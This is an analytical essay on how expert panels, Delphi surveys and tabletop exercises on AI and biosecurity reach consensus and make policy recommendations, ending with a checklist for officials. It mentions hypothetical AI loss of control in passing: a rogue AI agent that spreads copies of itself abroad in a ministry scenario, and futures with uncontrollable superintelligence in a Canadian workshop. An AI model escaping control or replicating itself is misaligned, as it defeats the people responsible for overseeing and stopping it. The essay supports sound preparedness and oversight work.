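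The organiser was the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine. It tested a two-stage design that governments were already discussing, in which a large open body narrows down the topic and a smaller one studies it in depth. The topic for the test was AI and the life sciences. The open stage took place online in November 2023, in two sessions with the same agenda so that people in different time zones could attend.

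In Trieste, participants heard three briefings and split into two groups to discuss how AI might help or harm biotechnology, international cooperation and security. The organisers gave them personal name tags to stress that they spoke for themselves and not for their countries. A scientific adviser wrote a draft report overnight, which the participants discussed and revised. According to InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024), a permanent body would probably need about a month for this.

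Participants accepted a preliminary version as "an accurate record of the meeting discussions" and informally endorsed it, according to InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024). Accepting a record as accurate is a narrower form of agreement than sharing the views in it. A virologist, for example, can accept that somebody said AI will help poorer countries catch up and still disagree.

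The report does preserve a disagreement on that point. It suggests in one passage that AI tools could narrow the gap between countries with different resources, and warns in another that they could widen it. A note explains that the optimistic discussion had left out the money and expertise needed to use the tools. Summarizing both passages as "mixed effects on equity" would have hidden the reason for the difference.

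The organisers concluded that the exercise provided "compelling evidence" that such a body is feasible and beneficial. It showed that scientists from 32 countries can produce a text in two days, but the group made no recommendations, so it never had to agree on anything that would cost a government money or embarrass it. A harder test would be to have the same people judge whether a particular laboratory's work breaks the treaty. In September 2026 the advisory body was still a proposal, according to UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

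The rules behind other group reports also vary. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. A country's seat on the panel therefore doesn't mean that it endorses the findings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is about what scientists should study. People who disagree about how likely loss of control is can easily agree that the question should be studied.

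### A Delphi process with 13 experts

A Delphi process replaces the impression of agreement with a count. Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026), in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, used one to study engineered biological weapons and how to prevent them. It combined surveys with discussions of threat scenarios, which makes it a useful model for exercise organisers. It worked as follows:

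1. The researchers reviewed the literature and contacted 25 biosecurity specialists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Thirteen agreed to take part.
2. In February 2024, two interviewers spoke to each expert separately. The experts did not see the questions in advance.
3. The researchers turned the answers into an online survey with 131 items, and 12 of the experts completed it.
4. They removed the items on which the experts already agreed and sent out the remaining 121 in a second round.
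5. The experts also had two weeks to assess three invented attacks, which they discussed in an online workshop in April 2024. Together with the researchers, they then developed a fourth.
6. In August 2024, a second workshop discussed the survey results and sketched policy recommendations. Ten experts took part in the workshops.

Sabra and colleagues withheld the scenario results because they could be an information hazard, so readers can't check which attacks the experts had in mind. They can see how the experts answered the survey.

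The researchers required 80% agreement for consensus on a yes-or-no question, and 75% on the same answer for a question with a scale, such as "very low" to "very high". They expected many conflicting views, so they added "tendential consensus" for cases where the group leaned one way without fully agreeing. It was strong if 75% of answers fell within two neighbouring points on the scale, and weak if 75% fell within three.

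Weak tendential consensus is too easy to reach. Most of the scales had five points, so three neighbouring points cover more than half of the scale. If six experts answered "low" and the other six "high", all 12 answers would fall within three neighbouring points, and an evenly split panel would count as a weak tendential consensus. Three questions had only three possible answers, so any set of answers to them would meet the rule.

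Another way to judge the rules is to ask how often 12 people would meet them by choosing among five answers at random:

| Level of agreement | Where at least 9 of the 12 answers must fall | Chance with random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | On one point | 0.03% |
| Strong tendential consensus or better | Within two neighbouring points | 6% |
| Weak tendential consensus or better | Within three neighbouring points | 54% |

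Experts don't answer at random, so these figures are not the share of false results in the study. But random answers would get the label more than half the time, so it adds very little information, and the strong version is much more useful.

The experts agreed more about problems than about solutions. They reached consensus that specialists know too little about biological weapons and that existing regulations will not keep up with the science. They ranked raising awareness first among the measures, but with only strong tendential consensus, and they did not agree on how to do it. One suggestion, incentives, had weak tendential consensus, yet Sabra and colleagues include it among recommendations they call "consensus-driven" in their abstract. They also wrote the detailed recommendations after the workshop from rough notes, so the consensus thresholds apply to the survey answers, not the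 final text.

A percentage can also make a result look stronger when its denominator excludes some participants. Sabra and colleagues asked when engineered agents might become more relevant than conventional ones. Eleven of the 12 experts said within 50 years, and eight of those 11 (73%) said within ten. Those eight are 67% of all 12 experts.

### When one person decides

Suppose all 13 experts on a panel vote on a proposal that needs 75% support. It passes with ten votes (77%) but fails with nine (69%). One person's vote therefore determines whether the report states that "the experts reached consensus" or "the experts did not agree", although the panel's views are almost the same in both cases.

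A dropout can have the same effect. If nine experts support the proposal and four oppose it, it fails. If one opponent then stops answering emails, nine of the remaining 12 are in favour, or 75%, and the proposal passes without anybody changing their mind. Organisers should give the number of votes as well as the percentage, and report how the people who left had answered in earlier rounds.

The vote is also weak evidence of what experts outside the panel think. Even if the 13 were a random sample, ten votes out of 13 would be compatible with support from between 50% and 92% of all experts (95% Wilson interval). For nine votes, the interval is 42% to 87%. These intervals overlap so much that it would be a mistake to base a policy on the difference between nine and ten votes. The panel was not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger.

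A threshold is still worth having, as long as the organisers choose it before they see the answers. Otherwise they can set it just below whatever level of agreement they find, such as 75% when 77% agree.

### A larger panel and a different rule

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reduces the problem of small numbers of participants by surveying 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts answered surveys in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons for them, and could revise their answers.

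The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. If 75% of 163 randomly chosen experts supported a proposal, the 95% interval would run from about 68% to 81%, far narrower than for 13 people. However, a larger panel does not correct for bias in who chooses to join. The researchers invited 826 people through the two recruitment channels they could track, and 163 people completed the survey. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

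The rule for consensus had two parts. At least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to be exactly on it. Applied to 12 people, that means 11 near the median and eight on it. This rule treats dissent differently from the 75% rule:

- If nine experts answer "high" and three answer "very low", they have consensus under the 75% rule but not under the 90% rule, because three people strongly disagree.
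- If eight answer "high" and four answer "very high", they have consensus under the 90% rule but not under the 75% rule, although nobody disagrees by much.

The 90% rule is better for a statement that claims to speak for a group, because it lets a serious minority block the statement, while the 75% rule is better for finding the most popular answer.

The experts mostly agreed at the ends of the scale. They reached consensus 81% of the time when their median answer was that a group was "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, but only 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable". The scale itself may explain part of this difference, since people who think a danger is very large and people who think it is enormous have to choose the same top answer.

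The study's most striking result, that 18 of 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, comes from averaging the experts' probability estimates rather than from the consensus rule. Averaging is reasonable here, because a threshold would have discarded the experts' uncertainty, but it can hide a deep split. If half the panel says 1% and the other half says 21%, the average is 11%, which no one on the panel believes. The experts did differ sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes were. When they chose their three greatest concerns, even the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists.

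### Recording dissent

Scientists with experience of international advisory bodies told a UN meeting in August 2026 that recording dissenting views openly in a final report can be legitimate and is often more useful, UNIDIR reports. Organisers often see dissent as a failure to complete their work.

When participants disagree, it helps to find out whether they disagree about facts or values, a distinction made in the study of 272 experts. Better evidence could settle whether hospitals are vulnerable to a certain risk, since that is mostly a factual question. Another survey round is unlikely to resolve whether a cloud company should be responsible for what its customers' AI agents do, which is mostly a question of values. The Munich participants' argument about punitive measures involved both kinds of question, along with a forecast about whether countries would ever agree on enforcement. If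 a report says only that participants were divided, a government can't tell which of these to work on.

Sabra and colleagues used their second workshop to discuss questions on which the experts clearly disagreed, and compared them with questions on which the experts had reached tendential consensus. They wanted to prevent false consensus, where people seem to agree because of bias or social pressure. This is a better use of workshop time than refining points everyone accepts. The researchers admit that another survey round might have produced more consensus, but they prioritized discussing the disagreements.

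Severance and colleagues also deserve credit for including some views that only one participant expressed. For example, a Munich participant argued that states have less need of AI to build biological weapons because they already have the experts.

For each disputed point, a report can give the exact wording, the votes and the best objection in the dissenters' own words. The dissenters should check the objection as it appears in the report, because people who won an argument tend to summarise the other side badly.

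### Preventing false agreement

Discussion can produce agreement simply because people hear one another. Sabra and colleagues gave up anonymity in their workshops, which they acknowledge may have led some experts to go along with the majority. They tried to reduce the problem with small mixed groups, but the experts objected, preferring to talk all together. Anonymous surveys have a milder version of this problem, because a chart of everyone's answers shows people what most others think. As in an exercise, organisers should record why people change their answers, and should also report the first-round result if few people can explain their changes.

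Deference is a particular danger when a group approves a text, because few people will rewrite a chair's draft in front of the chair. In Munich, NTI's own chief executive was one of the two chairs. Personal name tags like those in Trieste may help scientists disagree with their own governments, but not with a famous colleague. Organisers can ask somebody with no stake in the result to write the draft. They can then collect anonymous comments on each sentence before putting it to a secret vote.

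The selection of like-minded people is harder to notice, because panels look varied to their own members. Sabra and colleagues included people from government, the armed forces, industry and universities, but all were biosecurity specialists from German-speaking countries. The researchers invited no one as an expert on AI, and later thought this might have been a mistake. Both this study and the larger one asked participants to suggest others, which tends to bring in people who already know one another.

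The same people and institutions also appear in several of these texts. Gunnar Jeremias, who co-wrote the Delphi study, gave a briefing in Trieste. The Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland had a member on the Delphi panel and a vice-chair in Trieste. Maria Espona and Nicole Wheeler, who also had roles in Trieste, signed NTI's statement. Sabra and colleagues cite that statement as consistent with their own findings. This overlap isn't improper in a small field, but it makes agreement among the three texts much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

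Organisers can publish how many people they invited and how many declined. For a stronger check on selection bias, they can let a known critic choose a second panel to rate the same sentences. If support falls from 90% in the first panel to 50% in the second, the statement describes one community's opinion, and the organisers should say so in their report.

Vague wording is the easiest problem to fix. In the Trieste report, "some experts" see AI as a potential game-changer for biosecurity, but three pages later AI "is regarded as a potential game-changer", without the "some". The participants also "generally agreed" that a technical discussion in a working group "might be a useful approach", which hardly anyone would oppose. Such phrases often survive because more precise wording would take longer to agree on.

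Experts can misread even a carefully prepared question. In the larger Delphi study, some experts thought a question about risks to the welfare of AI systems was about harm to people, and the researchers left those ratings out of their charts. Before the survey, the researchers had asked six experts to think aloud while answering, and found that they had set one threshold for a catastrophe too low. An exercise organiser can test questions this way with two or three colleagues in an afternoon.

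The finance ministry could split its sentence about shutdown powers into claims that someone can reject. All ten guests might support "The government should be able to act quickly against a dangerous AI agent." Only four might support "The cyber agency may order a cloud company to switch off a customer's machines within an hour, without asking a judge", with five opposed and one unsure. The second result would look worse in a press release, but the minister would learn from it that the group disagrees about whether the agency should have to ask a judge first.

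## Turning findings into policy recommendations

The finance minister now knows that four guests would let the cyber agency order a shutdown without asking a judge and five would not. The government could pass a law, sign contracts with cloud companies in advance, keep a judge on call overnight or do nothing. The exercise doesn't show which of these is best, because the group never tried any of them.

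### Five steps from a finding to a recommendation

An exercise helps with some of the steps much more than with others:

| Step | What an exercise can supply | What other evidence must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Name the gap | Examples of officials with conflicting beliefs or plans | What the law and existing plans say |
| Choose a measure | Ideas, and objections from people who would have to use it | Experience in other countries and industries |
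| Show that it would have changed the outcome | A comparison of groups with and without the measure | Technical tests and real incidents |
| Weigh its cost and the alternatives | Side effects that the designers missed | Prices, and estimates of probability and harm |
| Name who must act | Which offices participants tried to call | Who has the legal power and the budget |

The gap an exercise reveals is easy to misidentify. Suppose the officials playing think no agency can order a shutdown, but a lawyer finds an old statute that lets the cyber agency do so. The gap is then in officials' knowledge of the law, and a one-page memo would fix it with less effort than a bill.

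Authors often skip the third step, but they can check roughly by going back through the story and asking which event the measure would have prevented. A faster order would have stopped the ministry's rogue agent at home on Tuesday but not the copies abroad, so the minister might also want an agreement with other governments. But the facilitator invented those copies, so before the ministry spends a year negotiating, somebody should test whether such copies could survive.

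The ministry's invented event tree shows why the fourth step needs outside evidence. In that tree, a playbook cuts the annual risk of a serious failure from 0.6% to 0.28%. If the playbook costs £10 million and lasts five years, it prevents 0.016 failures on average (5 × 0.32%), so it pays for itself only if a failure would cost more than £625 million.

Suppose that for £1 million over the same five years, banks could raise their chance of noticing the agent in time from 80% to 95%. Without a playbook, this would cut the annual risk only to 0.525%, but it would pay for itself once a failure cost more than about £267 million. The monitoring removes less risk than the playbook but is better value for money. A group that discussed only the playbook would not have found this out. If the agent is ten times less likely to get out of control, both break-even figures are ten times higher.

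The last step is to name someone who can act on the recommendation. A recommendation that begins "Governments should" assigns the task to no particular office, and few reports on the European pandemic exercises specified who should follow up. It helps if someone from the office concerned attended the exercise, because they could say at once if the office lacked the money or the authority.

### NTI's four recommendations

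Severance and colleagues drew four recommendations from the six findings of the Munich exercise. The 14 senior leaders who took part did not necessarily support these recommendations, so officials shouldn't attribute them to the participants when briefing ministers.

The first two findings, that the attack is plausible and that AI is lowering the barriers to biological weapons, are reasons to do something. The other four say more about what to do:

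- **Finding 3:** existing security regimes cannot deal with AI-enabled biological threats, but there are many points at which to intervene.
- **Finding 4:** the developers of biological AI tools can lead in making them safer.
- **Finding 5:** the world needs an official international forum on these risks.
- **Finding 6:** safeguards should not unduly hold back useful science.

| Recommendation | Main findings behind it | What the authors added |
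|---|---|---|
| Governments, industry and philanthropists should fund research on safeguards | 3, 4 and 6 | A research programme that includes measures participants already thought feasible |
| Governments should set up AI safety and security institutes that also cover biology | 3, loosely | The institutes, which none of the six findings mentions |
| International partners should share best practices through a global platform | 4 and 5 | NTI's own forum as an example |
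| Scientists and security agencies should use AI to defend against disease | 3 and 6 | Particular uses, such as identifying engineered pathogens |

The second recommendation has the weakest link to the exercise. Participants showed little interest in entirely new regimes and preferred to improve existing ones. The proposal partly fits that preference, because ten countries and the European Union had already made commitments on such institutes at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The authors argue that independent testing by an institute would give companies credible proof that their safeguards work, and might reduce the need for restrictive rules. This argument is reasonable, but it comes from the authors' knowledge of policy, and a reader can assess it without referring to the fictional pandemic.

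#### Would the measures have stopped the attack?

Participants' favourite measure, managed access, might not have stopped the attack in the scenario. It requires people who want to use the riskiest tools to prove their institutional affiliation and scientific credentials and to document their project. The extremists had a fake startup and trained virologists, so they might well have passed. Managed access would be a more obvious obstacle to an amateur working alone. NTI could easily test this by having one participant apply for access as the fake startup while another, who doesn't know which applicants are genuine, reviews the applications.

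The extremists used the same cover story to buy synthetic DNA and equipment. Participants called the move from a digital design to a physical virus a crucial point for security measures, yet none of the four recommendations is for suppliers to check their customers more strictly. The closest is a suggestion that intelligence agencies use AI to look for suspicious purchasing patterns. Stricter customer checks may be missing because the exercise was about safeguards for AI tools, but a government that wanted to prevent this particular attack might start with the suppliers.

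NTI's epidemic model can test part of the fourth recommendation, to develop vaccines faster with AI. In the model, each infected person infects 1.44 others once control measures are in force. Vaccination alone would reduce this number to 1 when about 31% of people (1 − 1/1.44), or 2.4 billion, are immune. At the model's rate of 4 million doses a day, that would take about 600 days.

If vaccination had started on day 30 instead of day 400, about 19% of people would have had a dose by the end of the scenario. This could have slowed the outbreak and saved many lives, but probably wouldn't have stopped it from growing. AI that designs a vaccine in days would therefore help much more if factories could also produce doses faster, but the recommendation doesn't include faster production.

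#### NTI's own forum

Severance and colleagues' third recommendation is to build more international support for NTI's AIxBio Global Forum. Participants had wanted a forum that could also discuss "red lines", levels of AI capability that should trigger immediate intervention. The recommendation concentrates on best practices and doesn't mention red lines.

NTI discloses that the forum is its own, and an organisation that sees a need for a forum has good reason to start one. Participants also thought the Biological Weapons Convention and the World Health Organization lacked the expertise and agility for the job. But they didn't compare NTI's forum with other possible hosts, and Finding 5 calls for an "official" forum. A government asked to support NTI's forum should first compare it with the alternatives.

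### RAND's lists and the Canadian workshop

RAND stops at an earlier step than NTI, listing the capabilities and playbooks that participants lacked. Exercises are best at identifying such gaps, but an official still has to work out which item to buy first, at what price and from whose budget.

A study can go further in its recommendations without running an exercise. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. They assign most of their recommendations to particular groups. For example, they say AI developers should write procedures for escalating an incident and train with them regularly, and governments should consider making incident reporting mandatory.

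Officials in RAND's European exercises also wanted agreed thresholds. This overlap between the two reports is useful because their methods have different weaknesses. Exercise participants may ask for thresholds only because the scenario makes them decide when a crisis has begun, whereas anyone can check whether the companies' published safety frameworks contain thresholds. The reports are not fully independent, though, because they share an author, Henri van Soest.

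The Canadian workshop used a different method from both NTI and RAND. On 26 March 2025, CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, brought about 30 people to Ottawa, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. They received a background paper in advance. Instead of handling one crisis, they considered five possible states of AI in 2030:

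| Future | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI hardly improves | People misuse it | Promote adoption and strengthen cyberdefences |
| AI is advanced and mostly controllable, but society is vulnerable | People gradually lose influence over decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Rivals have superintelligent AI that they can control | A very fast war | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
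| One actor has such AI | Global tyranny | Cooperate to ensure that it serves humanity |
| Nobody can control superintelligent AI | Human extinction or permanent loss of power | Cooperate to prevent its development |

Working with several futures makes it easier to see when a recommendation depends on one of them. CIGI lists recommendations to remove regulatory obstacles to adopting AI and to identify areas, such as nuclear launch, where governments may need to limit adoption. A government can do both if it separates the areas carefully. But a ministry that wants to use AI to process benefit claims has reason to go faster in the first future and to be cautious in the second. Its officials also need to know which signs would show that one of these futures is arriving.

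The most ambitious recommendation is to prevent anyone in the world from developing artificial general intelligence until the risk is judged tolerable through a legitimate process. Canada can't do this alone, so CIGI suggests that if the leading AI powers won't cooperate now, other governments should prepare agreements those powers could join later. This is more useful to a Canadian official than a demand addressed to the US and Chinese governments.

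CIGI attributes the additional recommendations to participants, who could also comment on a draft of the report. It doesn't report how many people supported each recommendation, and it says the final text doesn't necessarily reflect everyone's views.

The workshop adds little support to CIGI's main conclusion that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. The organisers chose scenarios to illustrate neglected dangers, so participants were unlikely to conclude that such futures needed no preparation. CIGI argues more convincingly that remaining unprepared would be imprudent when progress is fast, investment is huge and credible scientists take the possibility seriously, but that argument can be assessed without a workshop.

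### What became of CISA's playbook

The AI exercises run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, led to a new procedure. In 2024 its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which works with companies and other governments, held two tabletop exercises with about 150 AI specialists in total. Microsoft and the AI company Scale AI hosted them. In January 2025 CISA published the resulting playbook, which explains how companies can voluntarily share information about incidents and flaws in AI systems, and what CISA may do with that information.

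The exercises probably improved the playbook, but they didn't show that voluntary sharing was the right measure. CISA had designed them to find opportunities to share information and ways for companies and government to work together, so it had largely chosen the measure beforehand. If a company had refused to share anything in one turn, participants would have had to discuss the mandatory reporting that Somani and colleagues want governments to consider, and they might have reached a different conclusion.

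JCDC, the unit behind the playbook, soon lost most of its support staff. After a major contract expired in July 2025, the number of contractors it had from that firm fell from more than 100 to 10, a person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. The unit had few federal employees and relied on contractors for everyday work such as writing memos and arranging meetings. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on its operations but didn't describe them.

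Legal protection for companies that share information about cyber threats also became less certain. A 2015 law that shields them lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then extended it only to 30 January 2026, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). Some companies said they would keep sharing during the lapse, while others would not say whether they would.

The government had also scrapped a programme that made companies comfortable discussing attacks with federal agencies. A healthcare industry representative told Cybersecurity Dive that the partnership was in "suspended animation".

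CISA became less central to the government's work on AI. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that a planned centre for sharing information about AI security was still under discussion in February 2026. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA had never replaced its chief AI officer. CISA also did not initially have access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could quickly find and exploit security flaws, although other agencies did.

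Other bodies then took on similar tasks. On 1 July 2026 the government launched ANCHOR-CI, a forum for sensitive talks with operators of critical infrastructure, according to an FDD brief (2026). Two weeks later the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software flaws found by AI (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reported that the government's new clearinghouse was already receiving information and deciding which flaws to fix first.

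By November, public discussions of the White House's AI task force left out CISA. In *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026), experts said the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without the agency.

CISA's director promised regular updates to the playbook, but the agency does not appear to have published a new edition. The announcement is now in the archive of CISA's website, but that doesn't necessarily mean CISA has withdrawn the playbook.

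The exercises led to a written procedure, the playbook, within about a year, but there is no public evidence that it changed how anyone handled an incident. The most useful figure would be the number of companies that have shared information under it. It is also unclear whether the 2026 bodies used any of the playbook's lessons.

The playbook was not necessarily badly written, but it depended on staff, legal protection and companies' trust, and much of that support weakened within a year of publication. Organisers can look for such dependencies by running an exercise twice with a draft playbook, the second time with a tenth of the staff and with company lawyers who advise against sharing anything.

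### AI companies rehearse the aftermath

AI companies also run exercises, some of them about politics. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They expected the catastrophe to be a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months.

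According to Curi, this planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives know that regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. In a statement, OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable, but did not mention any political purpose. Anthropic declined to comment.

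Sean Lawson, who writes a newsletter on AI literacy, argues in *The Day After 2* (2026) that this repeats a thirty-year pattern in American debates about cybersecurity. Participants assume that catastrophe is inevitable, that the public will panic, and that only the aftermath, or fear of it, will make Washington act. In his account, news media then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat, and people worry because serious people are worried. Lawson compares company exercises to marketing aimed at Congress and warns that appeals to fear often backfire.

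Lawson's history includes the method behind RAND's AI exercises. RAND named a series of exercises after *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which 100 million Americans watched. A 1996 RAND study described a scenario in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States is at war with Iran, and Lawson writes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

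The Iranian example is weaker than it looks, because one war can't show whether the 1996 warning was exaggerated, and American defences may be better partly because of such warnings. But Lawson is right that a scenario can seem to gain support by passing from one person to another. Suppose a company writes a scenario and briefs a senator on it, and the senator tells a reporter that the danger is serious. The reporter's readers now have two sources for the danger, the company and the senator, but nobody has learned anything new about cyberattacks.

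A scenario can still be accurate when a company has an interest in it, and Lawson agrees that contingency planning is important. Even someone who doubts that a catastrophe will happen within a year has good reason to rehearse, because a hospital that loses its records to an ordinary criminal needs many of the same contacts and backups as one attacked by an AI agent. Waiting is also risky if attackers are improving quickly. In August, more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the signatories sell security products, but British officials reported a rise in attacks that autumn, which is consistent with the warning.

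Congress also needs information that only the companies have. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models' hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) called the briefing one of the first of its kind for lawmakers. Lawmakers would be foolish to refuse such briefings just because the companies have an interest in the outcome.

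A staff member can separate a company's technical claims from its political forecasts. A government laboratory can test a claim such as "Our model found this flaw in this program." But "After an attack, Congress will panic and ban AI" is a forecast about the listener, made by someone who would lose money if it came true. The companies could also publish the exercise materials, with dangerous details removed, so that critics can see which policies the companies rehearsed.

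### Funders and organisers' interests

Organisers other than companies also benefit from their own recommendations. NTI recommends support for a forum it founded. CISA's playbook encourages companies to share information with CISA. The CIGI initiative behind the Canadian workshop exists to advance international governance of AI, and its report recommends international cooperation. Somani and colleagues work for an organisation that runs exercises, and they recommend regular exercises.

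Organisers tend to recommend solutions they already work on, which can be innocent, since people work on what they think is important. They may be right, but their enthusiasm is weak evidence that their own solution is better than someone else's.

Funding raises a similar issue. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has supported a lot of work on AI risk, funded NTI's exercise, and Severance and colleagues write that the exercise would not have been possible without this support. Open Philanthropy also supported the RAND centre behind the Day After AGI exercises. RAND says that donors have no influence on its findings, and there is no evidence that Open Philanthropy influenced either organisation's findings.

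A funder can still affect what officials hear without influencing any finding, by choosing which exercises to pay for. If it pays for ten exercises on engineered pandemics and none on errors in automated welfare decisions, officials will receive ten reports on pandemics, even if every author is honest. When reports share a funder, there is therefore good reason to look for similar results from organisers with other sources of money. Shared funding alone doesn't justify dismissing a report, since few people would pay for an exercise on a danger they consider unimportant.

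As a safeguard, exercise organizers could ask someone who would lose from a recommendation to review it before publication. For managed access, the reviewer might be a scientist who shares biological AI tools freely. NTI could then print the scientist's best objection next to the recommendation.

### A checklist for officials

An official who receives a report with recommendations can ask:

1. **Whose recommendation is it?** Look for a statement that the authors wrote it, and for the number of participants who supported it.
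2. **Which finding does it come from?** If no finding supports it, judge it as ordinary policy advice.
3. **Is the gap real?** Ask a lawyer, or the office concerned, whether the power or plan already exists.
4. **Which event in the scenario would it have prevented?** If the answer is "none", ask what else it is for.
5. **What does it cost, and what is the best alternative?** Include the option of doing nothing, and ask where any probabilities come from.
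6. **Who has to act, and can they?** Find the office, the legal power and the budget.
7. **What does it depend on?** Ask whether it would still work with fewer staff or without the companies' cooperation.
8. **Who gains from it?** Check the organisers, hosts and funders, then ask someone with the opposite interest for the best objection.
9. **How will anyone know whether it worked?** Choose a date and a number now, such as how many companies have used the playbook after a year.
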